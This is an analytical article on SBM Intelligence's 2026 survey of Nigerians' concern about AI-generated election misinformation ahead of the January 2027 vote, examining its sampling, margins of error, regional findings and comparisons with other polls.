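# The SBM Intelligence survey on AI misinformation and Nigeria's 2027 elections

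## The report and the election it is about

SBM Intelligence's *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box* reports that 66.5% of 829 survey respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI-generated political misinformation. SBM, or SB Morgen Intelligence, is a Nigerian firm that gathers market and security intelligence. It published the report in July 2026, six months before Nigeria's presidential election. By mid-July, *The business opportunity emerging from AI election misinformation in Nigeria* (Balogun, 2026) had reported SBM's suggestion that countering this misinformation could become one of the country's newest technology markets.

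According to TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared*, SBM surveyed people in eight states during April and May 2026 and also did desk research on how information circulates in Nigeria, the country's laws and regulators, and the policies of social media platforms. So some of the report's claims rest on what respondents said about themselves, and others on SBM's own reading of documents.

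### The elections of January and February 2027

Nigeria elects its president and both chambers of the National Assembly, the federal parliament, on Saturday 16 January 2027. It elects state governors and members of the state assemblies on Saturday 6 February, though a few states, including Anambra, Ekiti and Osun, elect their governors at other times.

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), which runs federal and state elections, had first set the two days for 20 February and 6 March. According to Oliji's *INEC Issues Revised Timetable for 2027 General Election*, the commission said it changed them because the Electoral Act 2026 had replaced the Act of 2022 and altered the legal deadlines that lead up to a vote. Channels Television reported that the 20 February date had also drawn criticism because it fell during Ramadan. INEC repeated the new January and February dates in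 November in *Why Nigerians Should Trust the Commission* (2026), and they still stood on 1 December, when its chairman, Joash Amupitan, briefed party leaders.

Eighteen parties have a presidential candidate. Ugwu (2026), in *INEC releases final list of presidential, legislative candidates*, names them, and three get most of the attention:

- Bola Tinubu, the sitting president, of the All Progressives Congress (APC)
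- Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president, of the African Democratic Congress
- Peter Obi, a senior opposition figure, of the Nigeria Democratic Congress

Atiku and Obi both ran in 2023 and lost to Tinubu. Tinubu's campaign centres on insecurity and the economic crisis. Of the 18 candidates, 16 are men and two are women (Suleiman, 2026, *Nigeria's Registered Voters Rise to 103 Million*).

The presidency is one of many offices being contested on the two days. The country has 109 Senate districts, 360 constituencies for the House of Representatives and 993 for the state assemblies, according to INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024). Amupitan said in the December briefing, carried by allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), that there were 15,524 candidates for all offices. Most are people whom few voters outside their own district could recognise by face or voice.

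SBM surveyed respondents in April and May 2026, while the parties were still choosing their candidates. The parties held their primaries between 23 April and 30 May, presidential campaigning began on 19 August, and INEC released its final list of candidates on 12 September. Respondents were therefore describing their concern about a campaign that had not yet begun.

INEC registers voters and issues their cards, publishes the lists of candidates, checks voters' identities at the polling unit with a device that reads fingerprints and faces, and adds up and declares the results. Amupitan, who has led it since October 2025, told the party leaders that cleaning up old records would reduce the register from about 103 million names to about 100 million, and that INEC would publish the final version on 15 December. Turnout fell from 53.7% of registered voters in 2011 to 26.7%, or about 25 million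 people, in 2023.

SBM breaks its results down by geopolitical zone. The zones are six customary groups of states with no governments of their own, and INEC uses them for administrative convenience. They differ a good deal in size, according to INEC's 2023 figures.

| Zone | States | Registered voters, 2023 | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| North West | Jigawa, Kaduna, Kano, Katsina, Kebbi, Sokoto, Zamfara | 22,255,562 | 23.8% |
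| South West | Ekiti, Lagos, Ogun, Ondo, Osun, Oyo | 17,958,966 | 19.2% |
| North Central | Benue, Kogi, Kwara, Nasarawa, Niger, Plateau and the Federal Capital Territory | 15,363,731 | 16.4% |
| South South | Akwa Ibom, Bayelsa, Cross River, Delta, Edo, Rivers | 14,440,714 | 15.4% |
| North East | Adamawa, Bauchi, Borno, Gombe, Taraba, Yobe | 12,542,429 | 13.4% |
| South East | Abia, Anambra, Ebonyi, Enugu, Imo | 10,907,606 | 11.7% |

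SBM considers the South East the zone most exposed to manipulation. It is the smallest of the six zones, with fewer than half as many registered voters as the North West.

### The results that did not upload in 2023

INEC goes into this election with a damaged reputation, and much of the damage dates from one day. When a polling unit finishes counting, officials announce the result in public, record it on a sheet and give copies to the parties' agents and to security agents. The figures then pass up through a series of collation centres, where officials add them together. INEC built the online INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV) to display an image of each polling unit's sheet, so anyone with an internet connection can compare the polling unit's figures with those a collation centre later declared.

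On 25 February 2023, Nigerians voted for a president and a National Assembly. Officials at the polling units could upload the result sheets for the legislative contests but not those for the presidential contest.

INEC published a full explanation a year later. In the passage carried in TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’*, the commission wrote that it had set up 470 "election types" in the system, which matches the number of contests held that day: one for president, 109 for the Senate and 360 for the House. The software filed each image in a folder belonging to a state. Uploads for the Senate and House worked because every seat lies within a state. The presidential contest covers the whole country, and the database did not link it to any state. According to the commission's account, quoted in The Quest Times, the application could not create a folder for the presidential sheets and returned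 a server error. INEC later fixed the fault and the sheets began to appear.

Opposition parties did not accept that the cause was technical and alleged foul play in favour of the APC, according to Leadership's coverage of INEC's account. INEC replied that the fault "did not affect the credibility of the election" because party agents already held paper copies of the results, Channels Television reported.

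INEC's explanation fits the odd pattern of the failure, in which two kinds of result were uploaded and the third was not, but it came twelve months late and from the body under suspicion. Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, which the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA prepared in partnership with election authorities, also attributes the failure to a configuration error. However, it relies mainly on interviews with the commission's own experts, so it adds little independent support. The point about paper copies is fair for the parties, but weaker for ordinary voters, who had no copies and relied on the portal to check results.

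The European Union had 110 observers in the country for the 2023 elections. Its mission's *The European Union Election Observation Mission presents its final report* lists real-time publication of results among six priority reforms. NDR's *EU Election Mission Faults 2023 Elections on Transparency, Makes Six Reform Recommendations* quotes the mission's judgement that confidence in INEC was "severely damaged during the presidential poll" and did not recover in the state elections three weeks later. Amupitan acknowledged in London in November 2026 that 2023 had left the commission with "a significant trust deficit" from which it had not fully recovered.

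He also said that INEC's audit after 2023 traced the worst failures in handling results to the collation centres, and that the system now blocks the upload of any polling-unit result that is inaccurate or shows more votes than it should. But the preliminary register that INEC released in the autumn reportedly contained voters' photographs that looked AI-generated, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), and the commission is investigating.

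Doubts about INEC matter here because it is the obvious body to correct a forged result sheet or a false announcement about polling hours that circulates on election day. A correction probably works less well on people who already doubt INEC.

### Misinformation, disinformation, deepfakes and cloned voices

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person sharing it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. A campaign worker who fakes a voice note and sends it out is spreading disinformation, but an aunt who believes it and forwards it to the family group is spreading only misinformation. SBM's headline figure concerns misinformation, so it includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate campaigns.

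A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*, by the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa, describes a deepfake video that had already spread from WhatsApp to Telegram by the time a recipient thought to have it checked. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in their voice, which can be shared as an ordinary voice note. The fake recording of Tinubu that SBM calls "a warning shot" circulated this way in May 2026.

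Some AI-made political content misleads without faking anyone's words, so it isn't a deepfake in this sense. An editor at Dubawa told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Nigerian parties were already using pictures of inflated crowds to suggest a large following. SBM's questions also cover such pictures.

### SBM's argument

SBM argues that convincing fakes are easy to make, that social media carries them to a large part of the public, that many people who receive them do not check them, and that Nigeria's laws and institutions are too weak to stop them.

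SBM stresses the language of fakes as much as the cost of making them. SBM, as quoted by TechCabal, describes tools that produce convincing material in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin as "now widely available and increasingly accessible to non-expert users". Nigerian politics happens largely in those languages, but fact-checkers work mostly in English, and SBM thinks INEC's monitoring is almost entirely in English too.

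Social media was the main source of political news for 52.1% of respondents, who named WhatsApp far more often than any other platform. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read a message. The company cannot read posts in a private group to label or remove false ones, as Facebook or X could with public posts. SBM concludes that the route from AI-generated content to a mass audience is "essentially unobstructed".

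The claim about checking relies on respondents' accounts of their own habits. About 12% said they do not verify political information before accepting or sharing it. SBM argues that even this minority could amount to millions of voters. It points to the South East, where it found both the highest share of people who do not check and the lowest level of concern about AI, a combination it calls the "Southeast Paradox".

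SBM complains that the institutions' responses are all late or incomplete. Legislators wrote the Cybercrimes Act before deepfakes existed. A bill to create an AI commission is pending but has no enforcement provisions. INEC set up an internal AI unit in 2025 and held a workshop on regulating AI in March 2026, which SBM describes as "a start, not a system". SBM wants organised and funded action, with deadlines, before January 2027.

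The claims about social media and checking draw on the survey, while those about making fakes and about institutions come mainly from the desk research. The 66.5% level of concern does not support any of the four claims, because people can be concerned about fakes whether or not fakes are cheap to make, spread widely or go unchecked. SBM also does not say that fakes will decide the result. According to TechCabal, SBM accepts in its report that researchers have found little evidence that AI-generated content alone changes how people vote, and sees the harm in lost trust and in how easily people can then dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated.

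Much of this care was missing from press coverage, and some of it from SBM's own summary, which opens with two-thirds of Nigerians being "alarmed" about the use of AI to mislead voters. TechCabal began its article by stating that most Nigerians "fear artificial intelligence will fuel political misinformation", which turns concern into an expectation. Other headlines from the same months went further but were not based on SBM's survey. The title of Deutsche Welle's November 2026 article called the coming election "marred" by AI disinformation, and Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria faces its first ‘deepfake election’, new report warns* was about a study by the communications consultancy Bloomwit Africa. SBM's 66.5% measures concern about a kind of content, but someone who saw it among such headlines could easily take it to mean that two Nigerians in three expect AI to disrupt the vote. A respondent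 could be very concerned that relatives will fall for a cloned voice and still expect the election to go ahead much as it would have without one.

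## How the survey was done and what its numbers can bear

SBM's question about AI was almost certainly part of a general election poll. In June 2026, a few weeks before the AI report came out, SBM released the first wave of its Voter Sentiment Tracker, which also had 829 respondents. According to Nairametrics' *Southwest likely to decide winner of 2027 presidential election* (2026), the tracker covered voter registration, turnout, voters' priorities, the candidates, confidence in the electoral process, media habits and concern about AI-driven misinformation. SBM is very unlikely to have run two surveys of exactly 829 people in the same spring and asked about AI in both. Coverage of the tracker is therefore useful, because SBM's summary of the AI report gives few details of the method beyond the number of respondents, states and zones.

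### How SBM found its respondents

Interviewers spoke to eligible voters face to face in markets, schools, hotels and viewing centres (halls where people pay to watch football together). Nairametrics and The Guardian Nigeria's *Eight in 10 Nigerians dissatisfied, decry insecurity, governance issues* (2026) both date the interviews to the third week of May 2026. TechCabal gives a wider range for the AI report, April to May.

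Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* dates the wide circulation of the fake Tinubu recording to 27 May. If the interviews ended in the third week of May, people answered before they could have heard about the recording, so the 66.5% isn't a reaction to it.

Accounts also differ on where SBM collected its data. The AI report gives eight states, while coverage of the tracker adds the Federal Capital Territory (FCT), the area around Abuja. Neither SBM's summary nor the press coverage names the states. SBM's managing partner, Ikemesit Effiong, said in an Arise News interview that the data came from the firm's Jollof Index, which tracks the cost of cooking a pot of jollof rice in various Nigerian cities. A price index doesn't measure opinions about AI, so he presumably meant that SBM used the same places and perhaps the same staff.

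Coverage of the index names most or all of those places. Nairametrics' *Average pot of jollof rice now costs N27528* (2025) mentions Bauchi, Kano and, for the South East, Awka and Onitsha, both in Anambra State. The news site Condia adds Abuja, Calabar, Port Harcourt, Lagos and Ibadan. Together these places cover seven states and the FCT, with two states in the South South, two in the South West, and one state or the FCT in each of the other four zones.

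SBM's percentages support the same conclusion. A given percentage, rounded to one decimal place, can come only from certain group sizes. In the AI report, 82.5% of South East respondents rely on social media and 42.7% do not verify. SBM Intelligence's *The SBM Voter Sentiment Tracker* (2026) reports that 87.4% in the region strongly intend to vote and 92.2% think the country is going in the wrong direction. BusinessDay's *Economic hardship, insecurity emerge dominant concerns across all regions* (2026) gives a fifth figure for the region, with 67.0% naming insecurity as the top issue. In a group of 103 people, these percentages correspond to 85, 44, 90, 95 and 69 respondents. No other group size below 200 produces all five, which is also good evidence that the AI report and the tracker share one set of interviews.

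The same exercise works for the other zones. The places and respondent numbers in this table are inferences, not figures from SBM.

| Zone | Probable places | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of 2023 register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North West | Kano | 102 | 12.3% | 23.8% |
| South West | Lagos, Oyo | 209 | 25.2% | 19.2% |
| North Central | FCT | 101 | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| South South | Cross River, Rivers | 210 | 25.3% | 15.4% |
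| North East | Bauchi | 104 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| South East | Anambra | 103 | 12.4% | 11.7% |

The six groups add up to 829. They also reproduce the tracker's main political result. SBM's zone percentages for Obi's party, the NDC, convert to 476 supporters, or 57.4% of the sample, which matches the national figure BusinessDay (2026) reported. The match is less exact on the direction of the country, where the zones combine to 79.0% but the published figure is 79.8%, leaving six or seven answers unaccounted for.

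SBM seems to have aimed for a little over 100 interviews in each of eight places. The confusion over "eight states" most likely arose because SBM counted the FCT as one of them. Interviewers may instead have split the North Central's 101 interviews between the FCT and a neighbouring state.

### The main results and their margins of error

If SBM had drawn its respondents at random from all eligible voters, the margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 66.5% who are concerned, that is 1.96 × √(0.665 × 0.335/829), or about 3.2 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the true figure would lie within that margin of the sample's figure.

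| Answer | Share | Respondents (approx.) | Margin if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI-generated political misinformation | 66.5% | 551 | ±3.2 |
| Social media is the main source of political news | 52.1% | 432 | ±3.4 |
| Cross-check political claims against other news sources | 53.3% | 442 | ±3.4 |
| Search online for confirmation | 20.9% | 173 | ±2.8 |
| Do not verify before accepting or sharing | about 12% | 99 | ±2.2 |

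A clear majority is concerned even at the bottom of the range, about 63%. The range for the social media figure is 48.7% to 55.5%, so even if the sample were random, the survey could not establish that most voters get their political news mainly from social media.

The three answers about checking add up to about 86%, which leaves 14% who said something else. SBM Intelligence's *Media mentions this week* reports Effiong as saying that only about 7% of voters regularly fact-check political information. This seems to contradict the table, in which 53.3% cross-check claims against other news, but the 7% may be people who chose one of the remaining answers, such as using a fact-checking website. Anyone quoting the survey can therefore make Nigerians look careful or careless by choosing between these figures.

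The margin of ±3.2 points is a minimum. People interviewed in the same market on the same day tend to resemble each other, so 100 interviews in one city give less information than 100 spread across the country. Legit.ng's *Yiaga Africa Speaks Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026) reported that Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society group that observes elections, interviewed 1,500 people by phone in every state and the FCT in December 2025 and gave a margin of ±4.26 points. The simple formula would give only ±2.5, so Yiaga's margin probably allows for this kind of loss. If SBM's sample lost precision in the same proportion, the margin on 66.5% would be about ±5.4 points. SBM's interviews were more concentrated than Yiaga's, so its loss could well be greater.

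### Who the sample leaves out

A margin of error does not account for the possibility that interviewers spoke to an unrepresentative mix of people. Pollsters usually correct for this partly by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less. BusinessDay reported that SBM did not weight the tracker against voter registration or demographic data.

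The sample does not match the zones' shares of registered voters. The North West has nearly a quarter of the voters but an eighth of the sample, and the South South has under a sixth of the voters but a quarter of the sample. This probably had little effect on the national figure for concern, 66.5%. The South East, where concern was lowest, already has about the right share of the sample. If concern were equal across the other five zones, weighting by the register would move the national figure to 66.7%. Concern surely varies among them, but for every ten points by which the North West differed from the southern zones that would lose weight to it, the national figure would shift by about one point. The effect of weighting can be tested directly on voting intention because SBM published the NDC's share in every zone. Weighting lowers the NDC's national share from 57.4% to about 56.9%.

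Weighting by zone can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of people within a zone. Obi is a former governor of Anambra, and his main ally in the NDC, Rabiu Kwankwaso, is a former governor of Kano. If the table is right, SBM surveyed only Anambra in the South East and only Kano in the North West, the home states of the party's two leaders. The NDC's 58.8% share for the North West would then be its share in Kano, which may overstate its support across the zone.

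The venues also bias the sample, because interviews in markets, schools, hotels and football halls will miss most villagers, people who stay at home, and many of the old and sick. The press accounts do not report how interviewers chose whom to approach or how many people refused. So this looks like a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

The electoral register gives a rough check on who the respondents were. It grew from 93.5 million names in 2023 to about 103 million, so roughly one registered voter in eleven is new. In the tracker, SBM Intelligence reported new registrations since 2023 among 49% of respondents in the South South, 33% in the South East and 18.6% in the North West. The new registrants in those three zones alone number about 156, or 19% of the whole sample. SBM may have included people who moved their registration or replaced a card. Still, a sample with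 at least twice the expected share of new voters is probably young.

A young, urban sample probably uses social media more than the electorate does, so 52.1% is likely too high for registered voters as a whole. Such a sample could either raise or lower the figure for concern. City dwellers who are often online have probably heard more about deepfakes, which could raise the figure. But BusinessDay reported that concern about AI-generated misinformation was growing "particularly among older voters", and if so, too many young respondents would lower it.

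That report seems to conflict with SBM's statement that the alarm "cuts across age, gender and education". Both could be true if concern is high at every age and somewhat higher among older people, but SBM's summary has no breakdown by age to confirm this. The survey also can't support the word "growing", which Nairametrics and BusinessDay both used or echoed, because it was the tracker's first wave and has no earlier figure for comparison.

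Before the 2023 election, SBM surveyed 11,534 people in all 36 states and the FCT. National Daily's *Obi expected to win 17 states, new survey shows* described that sample as reflecting the population by age, gender, religion, income and the rural-urban split. SBM projected that no candidate would win outright, according to Nairametrics' *Nigerians will need a second round to decide the next president* (2023), but Tinubu won in the first round. That miss is a reason for caution about the AI misinformation survey, which had one fourteenth as many respondents and covered at most nine places. It doesn't prove that the 2023 sample was bad, because forecasting also means guessing who will turn out and what undecided people will do.

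SBM is careful about this when it discusses the tracker. Effiong called the results a "snapshot of the headspace of likely voters" and not a prediction. But in its summary of the AI report, the firm applies the same percentages to "Nigerians" without qualification.

### What "concerned" could mean

SBM's summary and the press coverage also leave out the wording of the questions. "Extremely or very concerned" suggests a scale with at least two lower steps, perhaps "somewhat" and "not at all", but they don't show how the remaining 33.5% divide between them. The result would mean something quite different if that third were "somewhat concerned" than if they had never heard of a deepfake.

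The answers also depend on whether the interviewer explained what AI-generated misinformation is. An explanation with an alarming example would raise concern, and without an explanation some people would be answering about political lies in general. Either way, the interviewer has named the danger, and people are much more likely to express concern about a named danger than to bring it up when asked what worries them about the election. The AI question may also have come late in a conversation about insecurity, inflation and a government that most of these respondents dislike, which could have made them more inclined to express concern.

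KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found 49% of its Nigerian respondents concerned about AI-generated content manipulating elections. The two surveys differ in year, sample and probably wording, so the 17-point gap between KPMG's figure and SBM's does not show that concern has risen. The share of Nigerians who report concern depends on how they are asked.

### The South East

In the South East, 38.9% of respondents, or about 40 of 103, were extremely or very concerned, the lowest share of any zone. Forty of 103 is 38.8%, but SBM could have got 38.9% by rounding the shares for the two answers before adding them. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about ±9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere between 30% and 48%.

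The gap is still too large to be due to chance in random sampling. Of the 551 concerned people in the whole sample, 40 were in the South East. The other 511 were among the 726 respondents elsewhere, or 70%. The South East's share is about 32 points lower, with a margin of ±10. If the margin widened as much as Yiaga's did, to ±17, the difference would still exceed it.

The survey can't show that the South East is different. Anambra is only one of the zone's five states, and if all 103 interviews took place there, the finding is only about people who were in certain Anambra markets, schools, hotels and viewing centres. Onitsha is a trading city and Awka is the state capital. We don't know whether farmers in Ebonyi would give similar answers, and more interviews in Anambra wouldn't tell us.

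The interviewers could account for part of the gap. One small team may have done all the interviews in the state. If that team used its own Igbo translation of the questions, or read out "I don't check" as an option while other teams waited for people to volunteer it, the zone would stand out for reasons unrelated to its voters.

This possibility deserves attention because the gap in checking between the South East and the rest of the country is so extreme. About 44 respondents in the South East said they do not verify political information. The national figure of about 12% corresponds to some 99 people, so 44% of all non-verifiers came from an eighth of the sample. In the rest of the country there were about 55 among 726 respondents, which is under 8%. SBM called this fivefold difference the "Southeast Paradox". Such a difference between one zone and all the others is possible, but a pollster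 would normally want to repeat the result before naming it.

The combination of low concern and little checking in the South East may not be much of a paradox, because people who aren't worried about fakes have little reason to check for them. SBM regards it as a contradiction because it judges the zone to be the most exposed. The zone-wide percentages don't show whether the people who don't check are the same people who aren't concerned. Finding out would require comparing worried and unworried respondents within the South East.

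SBM's wording also goes well beyond its numbers. It describes the South East as a zone where "almost no one cross-checks what they read", but only 42.7% of respondents there said they do not verify. The other 57.3% (59 of 103 people) did not give that answer, though some of them may do no more than ask a friend. SBM adds that almost no one there thinks checking is necessary. It seems to base this on the level of concern about AI, which is a different matter and, at 38.9%, is not "almost no one" either.

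In a passage that TechCabal quotes, SBM writes that "more than four in ten" South East voters who get political information on WhatsApp, X or TikTok will share or act on it unchecked. But the 42.7% behind this claim appears to be a share of all respondents in the zone, not just those who use social media for news. Of the zone's 103 respondents, about 85 rely mainly on social media and 44 do not verify information, so between 26 and 44 people must be in both groups. The rate among those who rely on social media is therefore between 31% and 52%. The question was also about accepting *or* sharing information without verifying it, so some of the 44 may believe what they read but never forward anything.

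### From 12% to "millions of voters"

SBM's "millions" comes from taking 12% of the voter register. *103 million voters, three contenders* (Akinremi, 2026) uses the register's current total of 103 million, which gives about 12.4 million voters. INEC expects a cleaned register of about 100 million, which would give about 12 million.

The estimate assumes that 829 people in eight or nine places represent everyone on the register. Random error alone gives it a range of about 10 to 15 million. It also depends heavily on 44 interviews in the South East, which account for about 5 million people. Applying the rate of under 8% found elsewhere to the other five zones gives the remaining 7 million or so.

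It also treats everyone on the register as a voter. About 25 million people voted in 2023. If a similar number vote in January and they are no more careful than anyone else, 12% of them is 3 million. "Millions" is still accurate, but the number is about a quarter of what a reader might assume from the register.

A further assumption is that people describe their habits accurately. Here the error is probably in the opposite direction. Most people think they ought to check facts, so a respondent facing an interviewer in a market may well claim to do it more than they do. The true share of people who don't check political claims is likely to be higher than 12%, perhaps much higher.

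The weakest step in the argument is assuming that people who don't check information will spread misinformation. To become what TechCabal calls a conduit for misinformation, a person has to receive a fake and pass it on, and the survey's 12% figure measures neither. Many people who never verify anything may also never forward anything, while someone who does cross-check can still pass on a fake, for instance if their second source copied it from the first. The 12% is a reasonable sign that careless readers are numerous, but it doesn't show how many people will spread fakes.

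### Foreign influence and the answer "Dollar"

SBM also asked about foreign influence. Respondents named the United States most often, at 35.7%, while 11% named China and 7.5% named the United Kingdom. Another 11.9%, about 99 people, answered "Dollar". SBM concludes that Anglo-American influence accounts for "more than half the electorate's concerns".

The American and British answers together make 43.2%, and adding the "Dollar" answers brings the total to 55.1%. The margin of error on each total is about 3.4 points, too small to move either across 50%, so the claim depends on what the 99 people who said "Dollar" meant. SBM treats the word as slang for the same concern about America. Some of them probably did mean that, but Nigerians also talk about the dollar when they mean the exchange rate, the price of imported goods, or the cash that changes hands in politics, and the parties were holding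 their primaries during the interviews. An answer like "Dollar" suggests that respondents replied in their own words and that someone at SBM sorted the replies afterwards. A cautious analyst would have kept "Dollar" as a separate category.

Respondents who named a country as the main foreign influence in Nigeria may welcome that influence. SBM describes the United States as the country people *perceive* as the main foreign influence, but two sentences later it counts *concerns*. *Nigerians favour open trade* (2026), a report from Afrobarometer, a research network that polls across Africa, shows that majorities of Nigerians welcome the economic and political influence of both the United States and China.

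## Why people worry about AI fakes, and how this compares with other election fears

A person can be very concerned about AI-generated political misinformation without ever having seen any. The concern may rest on how common they think fakes are, how easily they think other people fall for them, or how much damage they expect as a result. SBM's 66.5% figure doesn't separate these reasons, and it doesn't show how many respondents had come across a fake, could recognise one, or thought one might change their own vote.

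People's answers about a general danger and a personal one can differ a lot. In Yiaga Africa's September 2026 survey of 2,470 adults, 82% were very concerned that insecurity could affect the conduct of the elections, but only 61% feared that violence could prevent them from voting, according to a Premium Times article republished by allAfrica. Most of that 61% still said they were likely to vote. They must make up at least 45% of the sample, since 84% of all respondents said they were likely to vote. Without a similar pair of questions about AI, we can't tell how many of SBM's concerned respondents expected fakes to affect them personally.

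Corporate Accountability and Public Participation Africa (CAPPA), a civil society group, drew on answers from 287 Nigerians for a report it launched on 30 November 2026. *88% of Nigerians fear electoral violence ahead of 2027 polls* (Olabiyi, 2026) reported that 54.4% of respondents said they often encounter false information. But people can only count the falsehoods they noticed, so they will leave out a deepfake that fooled them and may include a true story they refused to believe.

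### Where the concern comes from

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, tested five possible reasons why some people see misinformation as more dangerous than others do. In February 2022 they recruited 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States through an online platform that pays study participants. Participants rated how serious a problem false news was and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could identify it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own ability at about 5.1 on average, and that of people in general at 3.5 in Britain and 3.3 in the United States.

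Participants who rated themselves furthest above others also tended to see the most danger in misinformation. Psychologists call this gap between self and others the third-person effect. Its correlation with perceived danger was the strongest of the five results, at 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dislike of new technology had a correlation of 0.16 in Britain and almost none in the United States. The third-person effect came mainly from low opinions of people in general, while participants' opinions of their friends and family made no significant difference.

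The evidence doesn't fully support the "because" in the title. The correlation could also arise if people who have read a lot about misinformation conclude that others are easily fooled. The five factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in perceived danger. A low opinion of others is also not necessarily mistaken. In the surveys, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were, but the typical participant had a bachelor's degree, and Altay and Acerbi accept that some of them were right.

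Those surveys were about misinformation in general, before AI tools were in wide use. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) studied AI directly in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. For their study, a polling company surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023, using quotas to make the sample resemble the adult population. It asked how concerned they were that someone might use AI to spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. Of the respondents, 44.6% were very concerned, 38.8% were somewhat concerned, 9.5% were not concerned and 7.1% did not know.

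Yan and colleagues had expected people who used AI tools to be less worried, but using them made almost no difference. News about AI mattered more, with the odds of being concerned rising by 28% for each step up a seven-step scale of how often people came across it. The odds were 47% higher among people who got their AI news from television than among those who did not, though this estimate was imprecise and the difference could be as small as 3%. The link with television was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

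This doesn't prove that news coverage makes people worry, since worried people may follow the news more closely. Still, the survey took place months before the best-known American case, the January 2024 phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. SBM's interviews probably also came before the fake Tinubu recording spread. Concern therefore seems to have been high in both countries before the fakes that people now cite as its cause.

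Some of this may not apply in Nigeria. Altay and Acerbi warn that their results might not hold in countries where people are less concerned about misinformation, trust the news more or are less hostile to their political opponents. Their participants worried about strangers being fooled, but many Nigerians receive political claims from people they know in WhatsApp groups, so they may worry more about relatives. Television may also matter less among SBM's respondents, about half of whom rely mainly on social media for political news.

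SBM's results fit the third-person effect. About three-quarters of respondents said they cross-check political claims or search online for confirmation, and two-thirds were concerned about AI misinformation, which mainly threatens people who don't check. Respondents in the South East checked the least and were also the least concerned. Similarly, in Altay and Acerbi's surveys, people more confident in their ability to spot false news were slightly more worried about it. But SBM's results show only a loose match between averages. A proper test would ask Nigerians to rate themselves and others, as Altay and Acerbi did.

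### Other polls before the election

In CAPPA's report, 87.8% of respondents feared violence, well above the 66.5% in SBM's survey. Olabiyi reported that CAPPA's 287 respondents came from 29 states and the FCT, an average of fewer than ten per state. If CAPPA had chosen them at random, the margin of error on 87.8% would be about ±4 points. Only 23% had witnessed or experienced electoral violence in 2023, so most of those who fear it are relying on what they have heard from others or the media.

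Yiaga's much larger survey covered every state and the FCT, reaching 2,066 people by phone and 404, mostly in rural areas, face to face. Eboesomi (2026), in *2027 Polls*, reported on 7 October that 34% were confident in INEC, compared with 45% in each of Yiaga's two earlier rounds. Ewepu (2026), in *2027*, described the question more narrowly, as confidence in INEC's ability to conduct credible elections.

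Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed a national sample of Nigerians face to face about false information between January and April 2025, as part of a 25-country study. Interviewers named several "possible international concerns" and asked whether each was a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat to Nigeria. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the exact wording.

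| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBM, spring 2026 | 829, in eight or nine places | AI-generated political misinformation | 66.5% extremely or very concerned |
| Yiaga, September 2026 | 2,470, every state and the FCT | Insecurity affecting the conduct of the elections | 82% very concerned |
| Yiaga, September 2026 | Same | Violence preventing the respondent from voting | 61% fear it could |
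| Yiaga, September 2026 | Same | INEC's ability to conduct credible elections | 34% confident |
| CAPPA, published November 2026 | 287, in 29 states and the FCT | Electoral violence and intimidation | 87.8% fear it |
| CAPPA, published November 2026 | Same | Credibility of the 2027 elections | 36.9% confident |
| Pew, January to April 2025 | National sample of adults | The spread of false information online | 58% call it a major threat |

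In 2020, Afrobarometer asked about 1,600 Nigerians whether social media makes people more likely to believe false news. The results can't be compared with SBM's because the question was about the effect on other people and was asked before convincing AI tools were widely available.

### Why these percentages can't be ranked

The order of the percentages in the last column depends largely on which answers each pollster counted as worry, so it doesn't show that AI misinformation worries Nigerians less than violence but more than being kept from voting. SBM counted the top two answers on its scale, Yiaga apparently counted only "very concerned", and CAPPA's 87.8% may include people with a mild fear. The Nigerian organisation ElectHER found that 96% of the women it surveyed were "concerned" about security on election day, which could mean anything from slight unease to dread.

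Whether Americans look more worried than Nigerians depends on which answers count as concern. Yan and colleagues' headline figure of 83.4% for Americans includes people who were only somewhat concerned, while SBM's 66.5% for Nigerians leaves out any milder answers. Counting only the 44.6% of Americans who were very concerned makes them look less worried than Nigerians, but that comparison isn't fair either, because SBM's respondents had two strong answers to choose from and the Americans had one.

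Figures for confidence are even harder to compare with figures for concern. The 66% of people outside Yiaga's 34% may include some who had no opinion or only a little confidence in INEC. Although that 66% is almost the same as SBM's figure, it doesn't show that Nigerians are equally worried about INEC and AI.

Some rankings of election concerns are based on online posts rather than surveys. In March 2026, the headline of Techeconomy's *CCC* (2026) called fake news and insecurity the "leading pre-election concerns in Nigeria". The Centre for Crisis Communication had used software to track posts on social media and news sites. This method measures what people post about, and a few very active accounts can post a great deal.

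### Where AI probably comes among voters' worries

Pew's study allows a fairer comparison because the same people rated every threat on the same scale.

| Possible threat to the country | Major threat, Nigeria | Minor threat, Nigeria | Major threat, median of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 89% | 9% | 69% |
| Condition of the global economy | 76% | 19% | 70% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 74% | 21% | 60% |
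| Spread of false information online | 58% | 31% | 72% |
| Global climate change | 54% | 33% | 67% |

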